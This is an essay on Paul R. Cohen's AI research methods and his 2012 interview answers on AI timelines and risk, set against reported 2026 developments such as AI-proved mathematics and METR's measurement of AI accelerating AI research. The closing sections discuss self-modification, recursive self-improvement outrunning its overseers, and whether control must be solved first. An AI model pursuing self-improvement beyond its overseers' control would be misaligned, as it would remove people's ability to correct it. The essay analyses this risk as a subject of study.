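# Paul R. Cohen on AI Risk and Timelines

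## Cohen's career and his standard for progress in AI, 1983–2005

Paul R. Cohen is an American computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence since the early 1980s. In 2011 he answered six questions about AI timelines and risk from Alexander Kruel, who was interviewing researchers and posting their replies on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. Cohen gave no dates. He expected machines to assist scientists for decades, thought that a machine able to understand what it reads would soon far outproduce people, and put the chance of human extinction from AI near zero.

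Cohen earned a doctorate in computer science and psychology at Stanford and joined the University of Massachusetts in 1983. He says in PQI's *Paul Cohen*, a profile for the Pittsburgh Quantum Institute, that he moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute in 2003 and to the University of Arizona, as head of computer science, in 2008. Cohen writes on his website that Arizona lent him to DARPA, the US defense research agency, from 2013 to 2017, where he designed and managed three research programs. He was then founding dean of the University of Pittsburgh's School of Computing and Information until July 2020, when he returned to research. The University of Pittsburgh's *Paul Cohen* page credits him with nearly 200 peer-reviewed articles. Right Click Save's *Paul Cohen*, an author note in an online art magazine, lists him as chief executive of Causerie.AI,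 a company that extracts knowledge from text.

In the PQI profile, Cohen describes his methodological work with the motto "good problems and instruments produce good science." He worked on the instruments first because he thought his colleagues could not tell whether their programs amounted to progress.

### What the papers of 1990 left out

Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, complained that the field was wasting chances to understand programs it built at great expense. Cohen (1991) quantified this complaint in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. AAAI, the association behind the conference, received 926 submissions, and the proceedings held 160 papers. One person read all 160, dropped ten that he did not understand or could not classify, and recorded what each of the remaining 150 set out to do and how its authors tried to convince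 readers that they had done it.

| What the authors did | Papers, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Gave at least one example | 133 |
| Offered some kind of analysis | 104 |
| Described trials beyond a single example | 63 |
| Demonstrated performance | 45 |
| Stated a hypothesis or prediction | 25 |
| Probed a result, or reported an unexpected or negative one | 24 |

Only four papers reported a negative result. These counts are somewhat uncertain because the judgments were subjective and no second reader checked them. Cohen also refused to count worst-case complexity results, which prove how slowly an algorithm could run on the worst possible input, as predictions because they do not show how often such inputs occur. Including every complexity analysis in the survey would raise the total from 25 to at most 57, still under 40 percent.

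The papers fell into two groups. In 104 of them, researchers defined models, proved theorems or devised algorithms, mostly with abstract puzzles as examples or no examples. In 37, they built systems for tasks too big for any single algorithm. Eight papers did both. The system builders worked on realistic problems but offered less evidence. Of their papers, 43 percent contained any analysis, compared with 79 percent in the first group.

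A typical system paper reported that system S produces behavior B. Cohen objected that nobody had claimed S couldn't exist, so building it tested nothing. Building it also didn't show whether S was a good way to get B, why it worked, or when it would fail. By his standard, researchers understand a system when they can predict with some success how a change in its design or surroundings will change its behavior. Rough, qualitative predictions were enough, and so was a model of one critical component, such as a bottleneck.

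This made him wary of benchmarks, the shared test sets that DARPA was then introducing into some of its programs. He argued that researchers ran few experiments because they had few hypotheses, and that benchmarks would only add to the number of demonstrations. He immediately conceded that this overstated the case, since a poor score might lead people to find out why their systems did badly. Fourteen years later he built a whole essay on this concession.

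### Hypotheses, experiments and chance

Unlike other sciences, AI had no curriculum in research methods. Cohen (1995) tried to supply one in *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers how to find patterns in data, design experiments, test hypotheses, and build models that explain the results.

Cohen wanted a hypothesis to come with a reason. In *Basic Issues in Experiment Design* (1995), the opening of the book's third chapter, he imagines someone who thinks that one document-search system finds more of the relevant documents than another, perhaps because its parser handles compound nouns better. From that reason, the experimenter can work out what to vary: the parser and the share of compound nouns in the test questions. If the reason is right, the gap between the systems should depend on how common such nouns are, and the choice of parser shouldn't matter when there are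 none. The experimenter still has to use experimental control to rule out everything else that might cause the gap.

Cohen later taught this with an experiment of his own. He and his colleagues compared two methods, KOSO and KOSO\*, for sharing jobs among a ring of processors. They expected KOSO\* to finish sooner because it balanced the load better, but in the first trials it was 4 percent slower on average. Plots of the queues showed that KOSO\* did balance the load better, but that KOSO's processors also rarely ran out of work, and uneven queues don't slow the work while every processor is busy. So the team added processors until some went idle. They also rescaled run time to remove the effect of the number of jobs and processors, with 1 as the ideal. KOSO\* then averaged 1.40 and KOSO 1.61. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about two of every hundred experiments. Someone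 with no reason to expect a difference would probably have stopped after the first trials.

The standard formulas for working out what chance alone would produce rest on assumptions that computer programs often violate, such as that every run finishes. A randomization test makes fewer assumptions but needs more computing. Cohen and Kim's (1993) *A Bootstrap Test for Comparing Performance of Programs When Data Are Censored* includes invented data that can serve as an example, giving the times of two robots, A and B, on ten trials with a cutoff at 5,000.

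| Trial | Time of A | Time of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 400 |
| 2 | 290 | 280 |
| 3 | 600 | cut off |
| 4 | cut off | cut off |
| 5 | 200 | 300 |
| 6 | 600 | 820 |
| 7 | 30 | 120 |
| 8 | 800 | cut off |
| 9 | 55 | 120 |
| 10 | 190 | 400 |

Both robots finished seven of the trials. B was slower on six of them, by 100, 100, 220, 90, 65 and 210, and faster on the other by 10, so the total difference in A's favor is 775. If the robots were equally good, the two times on each trial could just as easily have been swapped, which would flip the sign of that difference. Only two of the 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of signs give A a lead of 775 or more. One is the pattern that occurred, and the other is the one where the 10 also counts for A, which makes 795. The chance of a lead this big between equal robots is therefore 2/128, or about 0.016. By the usual convention, anything below 0.05 counts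 as evidence of a real difference, so A is judged the better robot. With more trials there are too many patterns to list, so a computer samples them at random.

The result depends on how the test handles unfinished trials. The robots' average times over the runs they finished are close, 341 for A and 349 for B, because A's average includes two slow trials that B never completed. Cohen and Kim discuss an alternative by Etzioni and Etzioni that counts wins and scores the trial neither robot finished against A. A then has eight wins in ten, and if the robots were equally good, the probability of it winning at least that many would be 0.055, which is borderline. Cohen and Kim's own method pools all twenty times, repeatedly draws two samples of ten from the pool, and checks how often the averages of the finished runs differ as much as the real ones did. In their simulations, it detected true differences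 more often than the win count did in many conditions. It would find no significant difference here, however, because the averages it compares are only 8 apart.

The test gives the probability of so lopsided a result if the two techniques are the same, not the probability that A is really better, a distinction Yeh (2000) observes in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*. Yeh, who drew on Cohen's book for the method, also shows that the choice of test matters in practice. Two programs for finding grammatical relations had precision (the share of their answers that were correct) of 49 and 64 percent. A standard test that wrongly treated the two sets of answers as independent gave a probability between 10 and 20 percent for such a gap. A randomization test with about a million shuffles gave a probability under 4 percent.

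Cohen knew that good tools could produce pointless work. In *The Purposes of Experiments* (1995) he describes a researcher who compares the speed of two algorithms because many people use both, but who cannot say what anyone would do with the answer. He calls this a face value experiment. In *Ecological Validity* (1995) he admits that a book like his encourages well-designed experiments that can be "utterly vacuous", and quotes Steve Hanks on two studies in Tileworld, a simulated world so simple that the agent has at most four actions and perfect information. The best protection Cohen could offer was a worthwhile research question. He wrote less in the book about where a whole field should find such questions.

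### If not Turing's test

In his 2005 *AI Magazine* essay *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen asked which features of a challenge problem lead to more capable machines. A challenge problem is a task set for a whole field so that attempts at it drive and measure progress.

The field's oldest challenge was Alan Turing's, from 1950. In its usual modern form, an interrogator converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Cohen set aside the philosophical dispute over whether a winning machine would really think, remarking that nobody would stop doing AI if someone proved that machines can't think. He did like that the test serves as a proxy for the many other abilities a machine would need to win fairly.

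But Cohen thought the Turing test was nearly useless as a guide to research. It gives a single yes-or-no answer about many kinds of ability that researchers could test separately. No program was close to passing it in 2005. Cohen tried an entrant in the Loebner Prize, a contest modeled on the test. He told the program his daughter's name and asked for the name back, and it replied with an irrelevant question. A test that every program fails yields no information, and hardly anyone attempts it. Worst for a methodologist, failing the test doesn't show why the program failed. Cohen compared this to getting a rejection letter after a job interview and not knowing whether the problem was your qualifications or your shirt. He concluded that Turing had given AI a goal but that the field still needed tests.

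His favorite existing example was robot soccer. Its fifty-year goal, to beat the human world champions, is easy to understand, and a committee makes the rules a little harder each year. Early teams played on a ping-pong table, and those without robots competed in simulation. From this and other cases he drew up a list of features that a good challenge should have. Each round should be slightly beyond current systems. Success should be simple to state, and the score should show exactly what worked and what didn't. A computer should do the scoring if possible, since progress in machine translation had sped up once researchers could score their output daily. Entry should be cheap, and contestants should share their technology so that newcomers can start from last year's best. He also wanted challenges to test comprehension and knowledge rather than reward clever engineering alone. He offered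 these criteria as conjectures for the field to check against experience.

Cohen's most contentious demand was universal coverage, meaning that a system should handle any case in a broad class, even if it does so poorly at first. He thought a program that played any two-person strategy game, even badly, would be a good start, while one that played brilliant chess belonged to the field's past.

In Cohen's Handy Andy challenge, for example, a program must write a five-page report on any subject. He took the name from a news report about a student who charged up to $25 a page to write other students' term papers. In one version, programs compete against invited people, and everyone writes three essays in three hours with access to the web. Education professionals help choose the subjects and grade the essays. Cohen expected first-year programs to have a weak understanding of the question and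 piece reports together from web pages, which the search and summarization methods of the day could nearly do. Later programs might ask the user what was meant and organize their material, and still later ones would do some original writing. The five-page length was arbitrary but long enough for a program to make revealing mistakes. Programs had to accept any subject, from Jane Austen's poetry to penny stocks, because the web already covered nearly everything and the task was to make better use of it.

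Cohen argued against beginning with excellent reports on a few subjects and widening the range later. Half a century of AI had left him doubtful that narrow excellence ever broadens. He also drew an analogy with children, who do many things poorly but are complete agents from the start and get better at everything together. He called improving all abilities together the developmental strategy, as opposed to divide and conquer, in which researchers perfect the parts separately and hope to join them up. He suspected that if the soccer organizers had begun with separate contests in vision and navigation, nobody would yet have seen a robot team play a full game.

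The argument is suggestive but rests on few cases, and Cohen conceded that divide and conquer had served many sciences well. At least one later success in AI came from the approach he distrusted. DeepMind built a program that excelled only at Go, and within about two years had turned its methods into a single algorithm that mastered Go, chess and shogi. Handy Andy also fits poorly with Cohen's own list, because human graders are slow and disagree with each other, and he had asked for scoring that is objective and automatic where possible.

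### The essay after language models

Machines have since passed versions of the test that Cohen thought hopeless. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people chat with a person and a program side by side for five minutes and then pick the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, people picked it over the real human 73 percent of the time. Without the character, they picked it 36 percent of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses simple rules to turn the user's words back into questions, got 23 percent, slightly more than the 21 percent for GPT-4o, a far more capable system.

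So one of Cohen's three complaints no longer holds, at least for short conversations. The other two look stronger than they did in 2005. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 percent when it was given a part to play, without any new knowledge or skill. A test that puts ELIZA level with GPT-4o is a poor proxy for breadth of intellect, and serving as that proxy was the one virtue Cohen had granted it. A longer conversation with expert interrogators might be a better proxy, but it would still produce a single verdict.

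Handy Andy has held up better as a description of later AI. Any leading chatbot will write five pages on any subject, and since the winter of 2024–25 Google and OpenAI have offered "deep research" tools that search the web and then write a report with references, which is very close to the task Cohen set. The hard part is now the quality of the report, which he was willing to postpone, rather than coverage. The ample length he insisted on still leaves room for a system to misread a source or invent one.

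Language models also developed in the order he recommended, with coverage before quality. Developers trained them on text about everything, and the early ones would continue any passage on any topic, usually badly. Later models improved on many subjects at once. This is probably the best evidence for universal coverage as a strategy, and it came from outside the contests he had in mind. The main training task was to predict the next word, which a computer can score automatically billions of times. This required neither a steering committee nor a comprehension test designed in advance.

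Other parts of his program fared worse. Cohen hoped that entry would be cheap and technology shared, but training a leading model costs far more than a university can spend, and the companies that build the strongest models mostly keep them private. In the PQI profile, he describes his own research as an effort to raise robots or simulated agents as "babies" and to ground language in sensing and movement. Language models instead became fluent by training on text. They also do not meet the standard of his 1991 survey very well. Developers can forecast fairly accurately how a larger model's average error in predicting text will fall, but they are much less able to predict which tasks it will master or where it will fail.

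## His answers on when machines will match human scientists

Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers by email. *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, a LessWrong page about the series, reproduces his standard message. In it, he said he was not a journalist, wanted "an informal interview for a community blog", and hoped to estimate what academics knew and thought about risks from AI. Those who replied included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

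Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the series from 2011 to 2013. (XiXiDu was Kruel's forum name.) Cohen's answers appeared in the third installment, on 12 January 2012. Kruel must have finished that post in the few days before, because another respondent's reply links to a newspaper article of 8 January. Cohen's answers contain no similar clue to their date, so he may have written them in late 2011, but the questions he answered match a version that Kruel was still revising that week.

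The series is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, only twenty of whom gave a full set of dates. Kruel also printed anonymous notes from eleven people who declined to take part or didn't want their answers published, one of whom called speculation about AI a waste of time. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), about half of the participants worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities like a person's. People who choose that work probably expect it to succeed sooner than other AI researchers do.

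Forum members also criticized the questions, and some thought the emails sounded cranky enough to put researchers off the subject. Kruel answered that he had twice asked the forum for improvements. He had asked the first respondents about "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase several of them rejected as meaningless. By the time he reached Cohen, he was asking about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Later versions added "(or better, perhaps unevenly)". Cohen answered a version without that addition, and his second reply showed that it was needed.

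### No years, but "another few decades"

Kruel first asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such an AI, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. Cohen wished the answer were simple. He pointed out that AI programs had been making modest scientific discoveries, and finding or rediscovering bits of mathematics, since the 1970s. He named none, but Douglas Lenat's AM is a well-known example. It started from basic ideas about sets and rules of thumb about what is interesting, and arrived at prime numbers.

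If Kruel meant complete, autonomous scientists, Cohen saw "little reason to think that that's what we want." He wrote that people would be developing assistants, amplifiers and parts of the scientific process for "another few decades". Some researchers were aiming for an autonomous scientist, but when he had last looked, a couple of years earlier, he had seen showy demonstrations with little of interest inside. He expected more from people and machines working together, especially where the public took part, and gave Galaxy Zoo and Foldit as examples. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort galaxies by shape from telescope images. Foldit is a computer game in which players fold proteins, and in 2011 its players worked out the structure of a viral enzyme that specialists had failed to solve for over a decade.

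Cohen's reply combines a forecast with a claim about what people want. The claim now looks wrong, at least for AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The forecast, that the next few decades would bring assistants and amplifiers, still has years to run. It also doesn't answer Kruel's question about when machines will match scientists, because a machine could be as good as a scientist and still work as somebody's assistant.

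Other respondents did give years, including Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, and J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who had written a book on machine ethics. Both appeared in the same installment as Cohen.

| Respondent | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei Wang | As good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
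| J. Storrs Hall | The same | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Nils Nilsson | About 80 percent of human jobs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Roughly human-level machine intelligence | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Median of the twenty full answers | Varied with the wording | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Paul Cohen | None given | – | – | – |

Wang and Hall's dates were early even for this group. Interpolating linearly between their first two dates gives about a one in three chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2026. Whether anyone has reached it is arguable. Machines now match or beat most professionals at much of mathematics and programming, but a large part of science and engineering happens in laboratories and workshops. A 50 percent chance by 2030 looks far less rash now than it probably did in 2012. In October 2023, Korzekwa and others surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about a stricter milestone,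 unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task. The researchers' combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

Cohen had a decent reason to refuse to give a single date: if machines gain some abilities decades before others, one date leaves out most of what is interesting. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, made the same objection in an earlier installment, but he then estimated when machines would be able to do various shares of human jobs. Cohen could have done something similar. He had once criticized his colleagues for making so few predictions, yet his own answers here included little that anyone could check later.

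### "It isn't hard to do better than humans"

The second question was how much harder it would be, once someone had built the AI described in the first question, to build a substantially better one. Cohen replied that it "isn't hard" to outdo people. The earliest expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, had outperformed most humans. Nobody could beat a machine at chess. Google's search engine did what no person can, and he thought the cars Google was developing would probably drive better than people.

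The prediction about cars has held up well. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the cities where it operates. But Cohen's reply mostly doesn't answer the question. Kruel asked about going beyond a machine that already equals people in four broad fields, and each of Cohen's examples is a machine for one job. The examples do support the narrower point that human performance isn't an upper limit, since chess programs passed the best players and kept improving. They don't show that the same is true of science as a whole, because a scientist has to do many different things well.

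Wang and Hall took the question as Kruel meant it. Wang expected AI to surpass people in hardware and knowledge, and therefore in problem solving, but saw no evidence that it could be substantially better in the principles that define intelligence. Hall thought the difficulty was economic, and proposed making 20,000 copies of the AI and organizing them like a large company.

### "Generality is hard, specialization is easy"

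Kruel's third question was whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform people at typical academic research, as it "may soon" do at trivia contests, or whether people would always play an important role. IBM's Watson had already beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011.

Cohen considered Watson a greater accomplishment than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. One reason he gave was a lesson he drew from sixty years of AI, that "generality is hard, specialization is easy." Deep Blue could only play chess, while Watson had to handle clues about almost anything. This view fits his earlier demand for universal coverage.

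He then applied this to research. Scientists specialize, although he thought the best ones keep a broad enough view to notice connections that lead to new work. A narrow area of science should therefore be easier for a machine than the common sense a home-help robot needs. He thought it very likely that machines would do "much of the creative work and also the drudge work" in some areas of science.

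This was a bold forecast for 2012, and it fits poorly with his first answer, because a machine that does much of the creative work is more than an assistant in the usual sense. The two answers are compatible if people still choose the problems and decide what to do with the results, which may be what he meant.

Hall saw a different obstacle in the experimentation and data gathering that make up a large part of scientific research. He argued that this work is limited mostly by resources rather than intelligence, so smarter machines would not remove the bottleneck. His argument implies that machines should advance fastest in fields that need no laboratory.

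### Mathematics

That is roughly what happened. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. This resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

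OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents were copies of an unreleased model and could run code and message each other. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new result. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed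 by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost at "millions of dollars".

The arrangement is close to Hall's company of copies. It also supports Cohen's third answer, because on OpenAI's account machines did both the creative work and the drudge work in a specialized field. His first answer holds up less well, because "assistant" is a poor word for agents that produce the whole proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions are fair. People chose the problems, judged which one was promising and decided when the groups should share ideas, as a research director would.

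How much the machines relied on other people's ideas is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, although the company's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied more of the creative work than OpenAI's account suggests.

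A result from the following month looks more like the partnership that Cohen expected, except that people improved and explained a machine's idea, whereas Cohen's amplifiers were supposed to extend people's ideas. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had widely assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. The improvement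 has no practical use yet. For a million numbers, the new exponent alone saves about one percent of the steps. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solution either. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

Cohen's own two examples of partnership were both productive, as he predicted, but part of what the public contributed was work that machines could not yet do. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins nearly as accurately as experiments can, without any players. Astronomers now train neural networks on the votes of Galaxy Zoo's volunteers and use the networks to classify millions more galaxies.

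Cohen passed over computer-based proof checkers, which turned out to be central. He wrote that they were "apparently common in math", though he knew nothing about them. In 2012 few mathematicians used them. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it by fixed logical rules. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it, but nobody needs to trust the reasoning of 10,000 agents. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours. Developers can also use checkers to score a model's attempts automatically during training. Cohen had asked for this kind of automatic scoring in his 2005 essay.

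### Open-ended research and household robots

Outside mathematics the evidence is more mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, a skill Cohen had devoted much of a textbook to. Models and human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. This counts against the idea that machines will only supply parts of the process, since deciding what to try next is central to a scientist's job. However, the experiments all ran on computers, so we can infer little about sciences in which one trial takes months.

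Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reported a less favorable result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. These faults seem similar to those of the automated scientists Cohen dismissed in 2012.

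The two studies can both be right. TasteVal gave the models a defined problem and measured how efficiently they made progress on it. Epoch's staff also had to judge whether work was original and emphasized the right things, and models are weaker at that. An autonomous scientist would need both abilities, and on this evidence nobody has built one that works to a professional standard across a whole job.

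Cohen's comparison with the household robot has held up too. As he predicted, machines solved a famous problem in mathematics before they could be trusted with housework. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. A home-help robot that failed that often would be useless, and a real kitchen is harder to work in than a simulation.

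His explanation for that order is harder to defend. In his answer to Kruel, Cohen expected machines to succeed in science because a narrow field calls for a narrow machine, which is easier to build. But the machines that succeeded were general. GPT-6 Astra, which checked the Navier–Stokes proof, belongs to the same family as the model that steered the humanoid, and people use both for writing, programming and ordinary questions. These models were broad before they were skilled in particular fields, which is the order Cohen had recommended in 2005.

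He could reply that generality was hard, since it took the field about seventy years and enormous amounts of computing to get this far. That is historically fair, but once developers had general models, specialized skill did not come equally easily in every area. One of Epoch's tasks was to analyze a data center, a very narrow job. Two of Anthropic's models did it about as well as a contractor, and none did it as well as Epoch expects of its own staff. If specialization made tasks easy, models should do better at that job than at a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for ninety years. Whether a computer can check the answer seems to be a better predictor of how well models do.

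## His answers on self-improvement, safety and extinction

Kruel's last three questions were about self-modification, in which an AI system changes its own program or design. The worry is that each change could make the system better at finding the next one, until the people in charge of it can't keep up. Cohen answered all three questions in about 220 words.

### A machine that can read

In question 4, Kruel asked how likely it was that an AI with "(professional) human-level competence at general reasoning" could "self-modify its way up to vastly superhuman capabilities" within hours, days or five years. General reasoning meant reasoning competently across many fields, of which he listed science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

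Cohen gave no probability. He called human-level general reasoning "our greatest challenge" and thought it was "still well beyond our grasp". But he was "quite sure" that anything that could read and understand what it read would become "vastly more generative than humans" in "a matter of days, weeks or months".

This is a surprisingly strong claim from someone who expected decades of machine assistants. Cohen is also answering a slightly different question, since Kruel asked about an AI that improves by rewriting itself and Cohen's AI improves by reading, which it could do without changing its program. A machine could also be more generative than people, which presumably means producing more ideas, text and discoveries, without being better than them at everything.

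The idea that reading would set off a rapid change goes back at least to Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Cohen's 2005 essay summarized their suggestion that a program would eventually know enough to read online sources, and would then "go critical" and quickly master the world's knowledge. The phrase compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, because each thing the program learned would help it understand the next text. Lenat tried to reach that point with Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts that his staff began entering by hand in 1984. He planned for automatic learning to take over ten years later, but his staff were still adding knowledge by hand long after that.

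In 2002 Murray Burke, a DARPA program manager, proposed making the idea a challenge problem, in which a program would learn to read and read to learn. Cohen liked it because it tested two hypotheses. One was that researchers understood the meaning of a core of English well enough for a program to pick up the rest. The other was that reading alone would give the program enough information to learn new concepts. He warned that both could be wrong, since some people thought concepts needed grounding in the physical world. He also warned that nobody had a good estimate of when a program would go critical. By the time he answered Kruel, he was sure how fast the change would be, though he gave no new evidence for the speed and was still not sure when the change would come.

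### What happened when machines learned to read

Language models largely removed one doubt in the 2005 essay. They became fluent by training on text, and the early ones did so without a body, a hand-built core of the language or a formal list of concepts.

Cohen's forecast was about output, and a model that can use the research literature to prove new theorems understands what it reads well enough for that purpose. Someone could still defend the forecast by denying that the models understand what they read, which would mean the period in his forecast hasn't begun. But in 2005 Cohen had little patience for arguments about whether machines really think.

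It is more plausible that the change was slower than he said. Counting from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, machines could produce more text than people almost at once, but more than three years passed before they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Part of the reason may be that language models do most of their reading during training and normally keep nothing from what they read afterwards. They therefore normally lack the loop Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind, in which reading makes later reading easier. Instead, models now help people build the next models, which is closer to what Kruel asked about.

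METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 measuring that loop at Anthropic. Its staff examined internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

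Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to interpret it.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version.) Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra assumes that progress in algorithms has sped up by 2 to 3 times. Finding better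 algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments, and in her simple model the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labor. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times then requires 4 to 9 times the labor. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about 10 times the labor.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The match is less impressive than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent.

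*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, now includes a comment on METR's study that offers a rival explanation for the doubling. On a public index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful answers. Anthropic's models show one similar doubling, in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's doubling, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR's redacted evidence might rule this out, but the public evidence doesn't.

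METR's other finding is about pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

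Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human research could explain this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A stall followed by a catch-up would make the early slope too shallow and the later one too steep. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

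So the feedback has probably begun, but a doubling is far short of "vastly", and part of the doubling may have other causes. William Uther, who answered Kruel in the same installment as Cohen, had asked why there had been no "research lab singularity", since a lab of fifty people is surely smarter than one person and can work on building smarter labs. He added that perhaps one was already under way. That suggestion describes 2026 better than Cohen's days, weeks or months. The situation could change quickly, however. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the speed-up keeps compounding and AI reaches superintelligence (far beyond people in almost every field) within a year.

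### Should safety come first?

In question 5, Kruel asked how important it was to work out how "to make AI provably friendly to us and our values" before trying to build AI capable of "radical self-modification". He used "provably friendly" to mean proven safe for people and their values.

Cohen gave the "same answer as above." He said people could build "ultra specialist assistants" and so keep control and make the ethical decisions themselves, but couldn't go further until they solved the problems of general intelligence, such as vision, language understanding and reasoning.

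This fits badly with his previous answer, as the following argument shows:

1. A machine that understands what it reads would vastly outproduce people within days to months.
2. Someone will eventually build such a machine.
3. It could do great harm if people failed to control it.
4. Working out how to control it would take longer than a few months.
5. So people should do much of that work before they build it.

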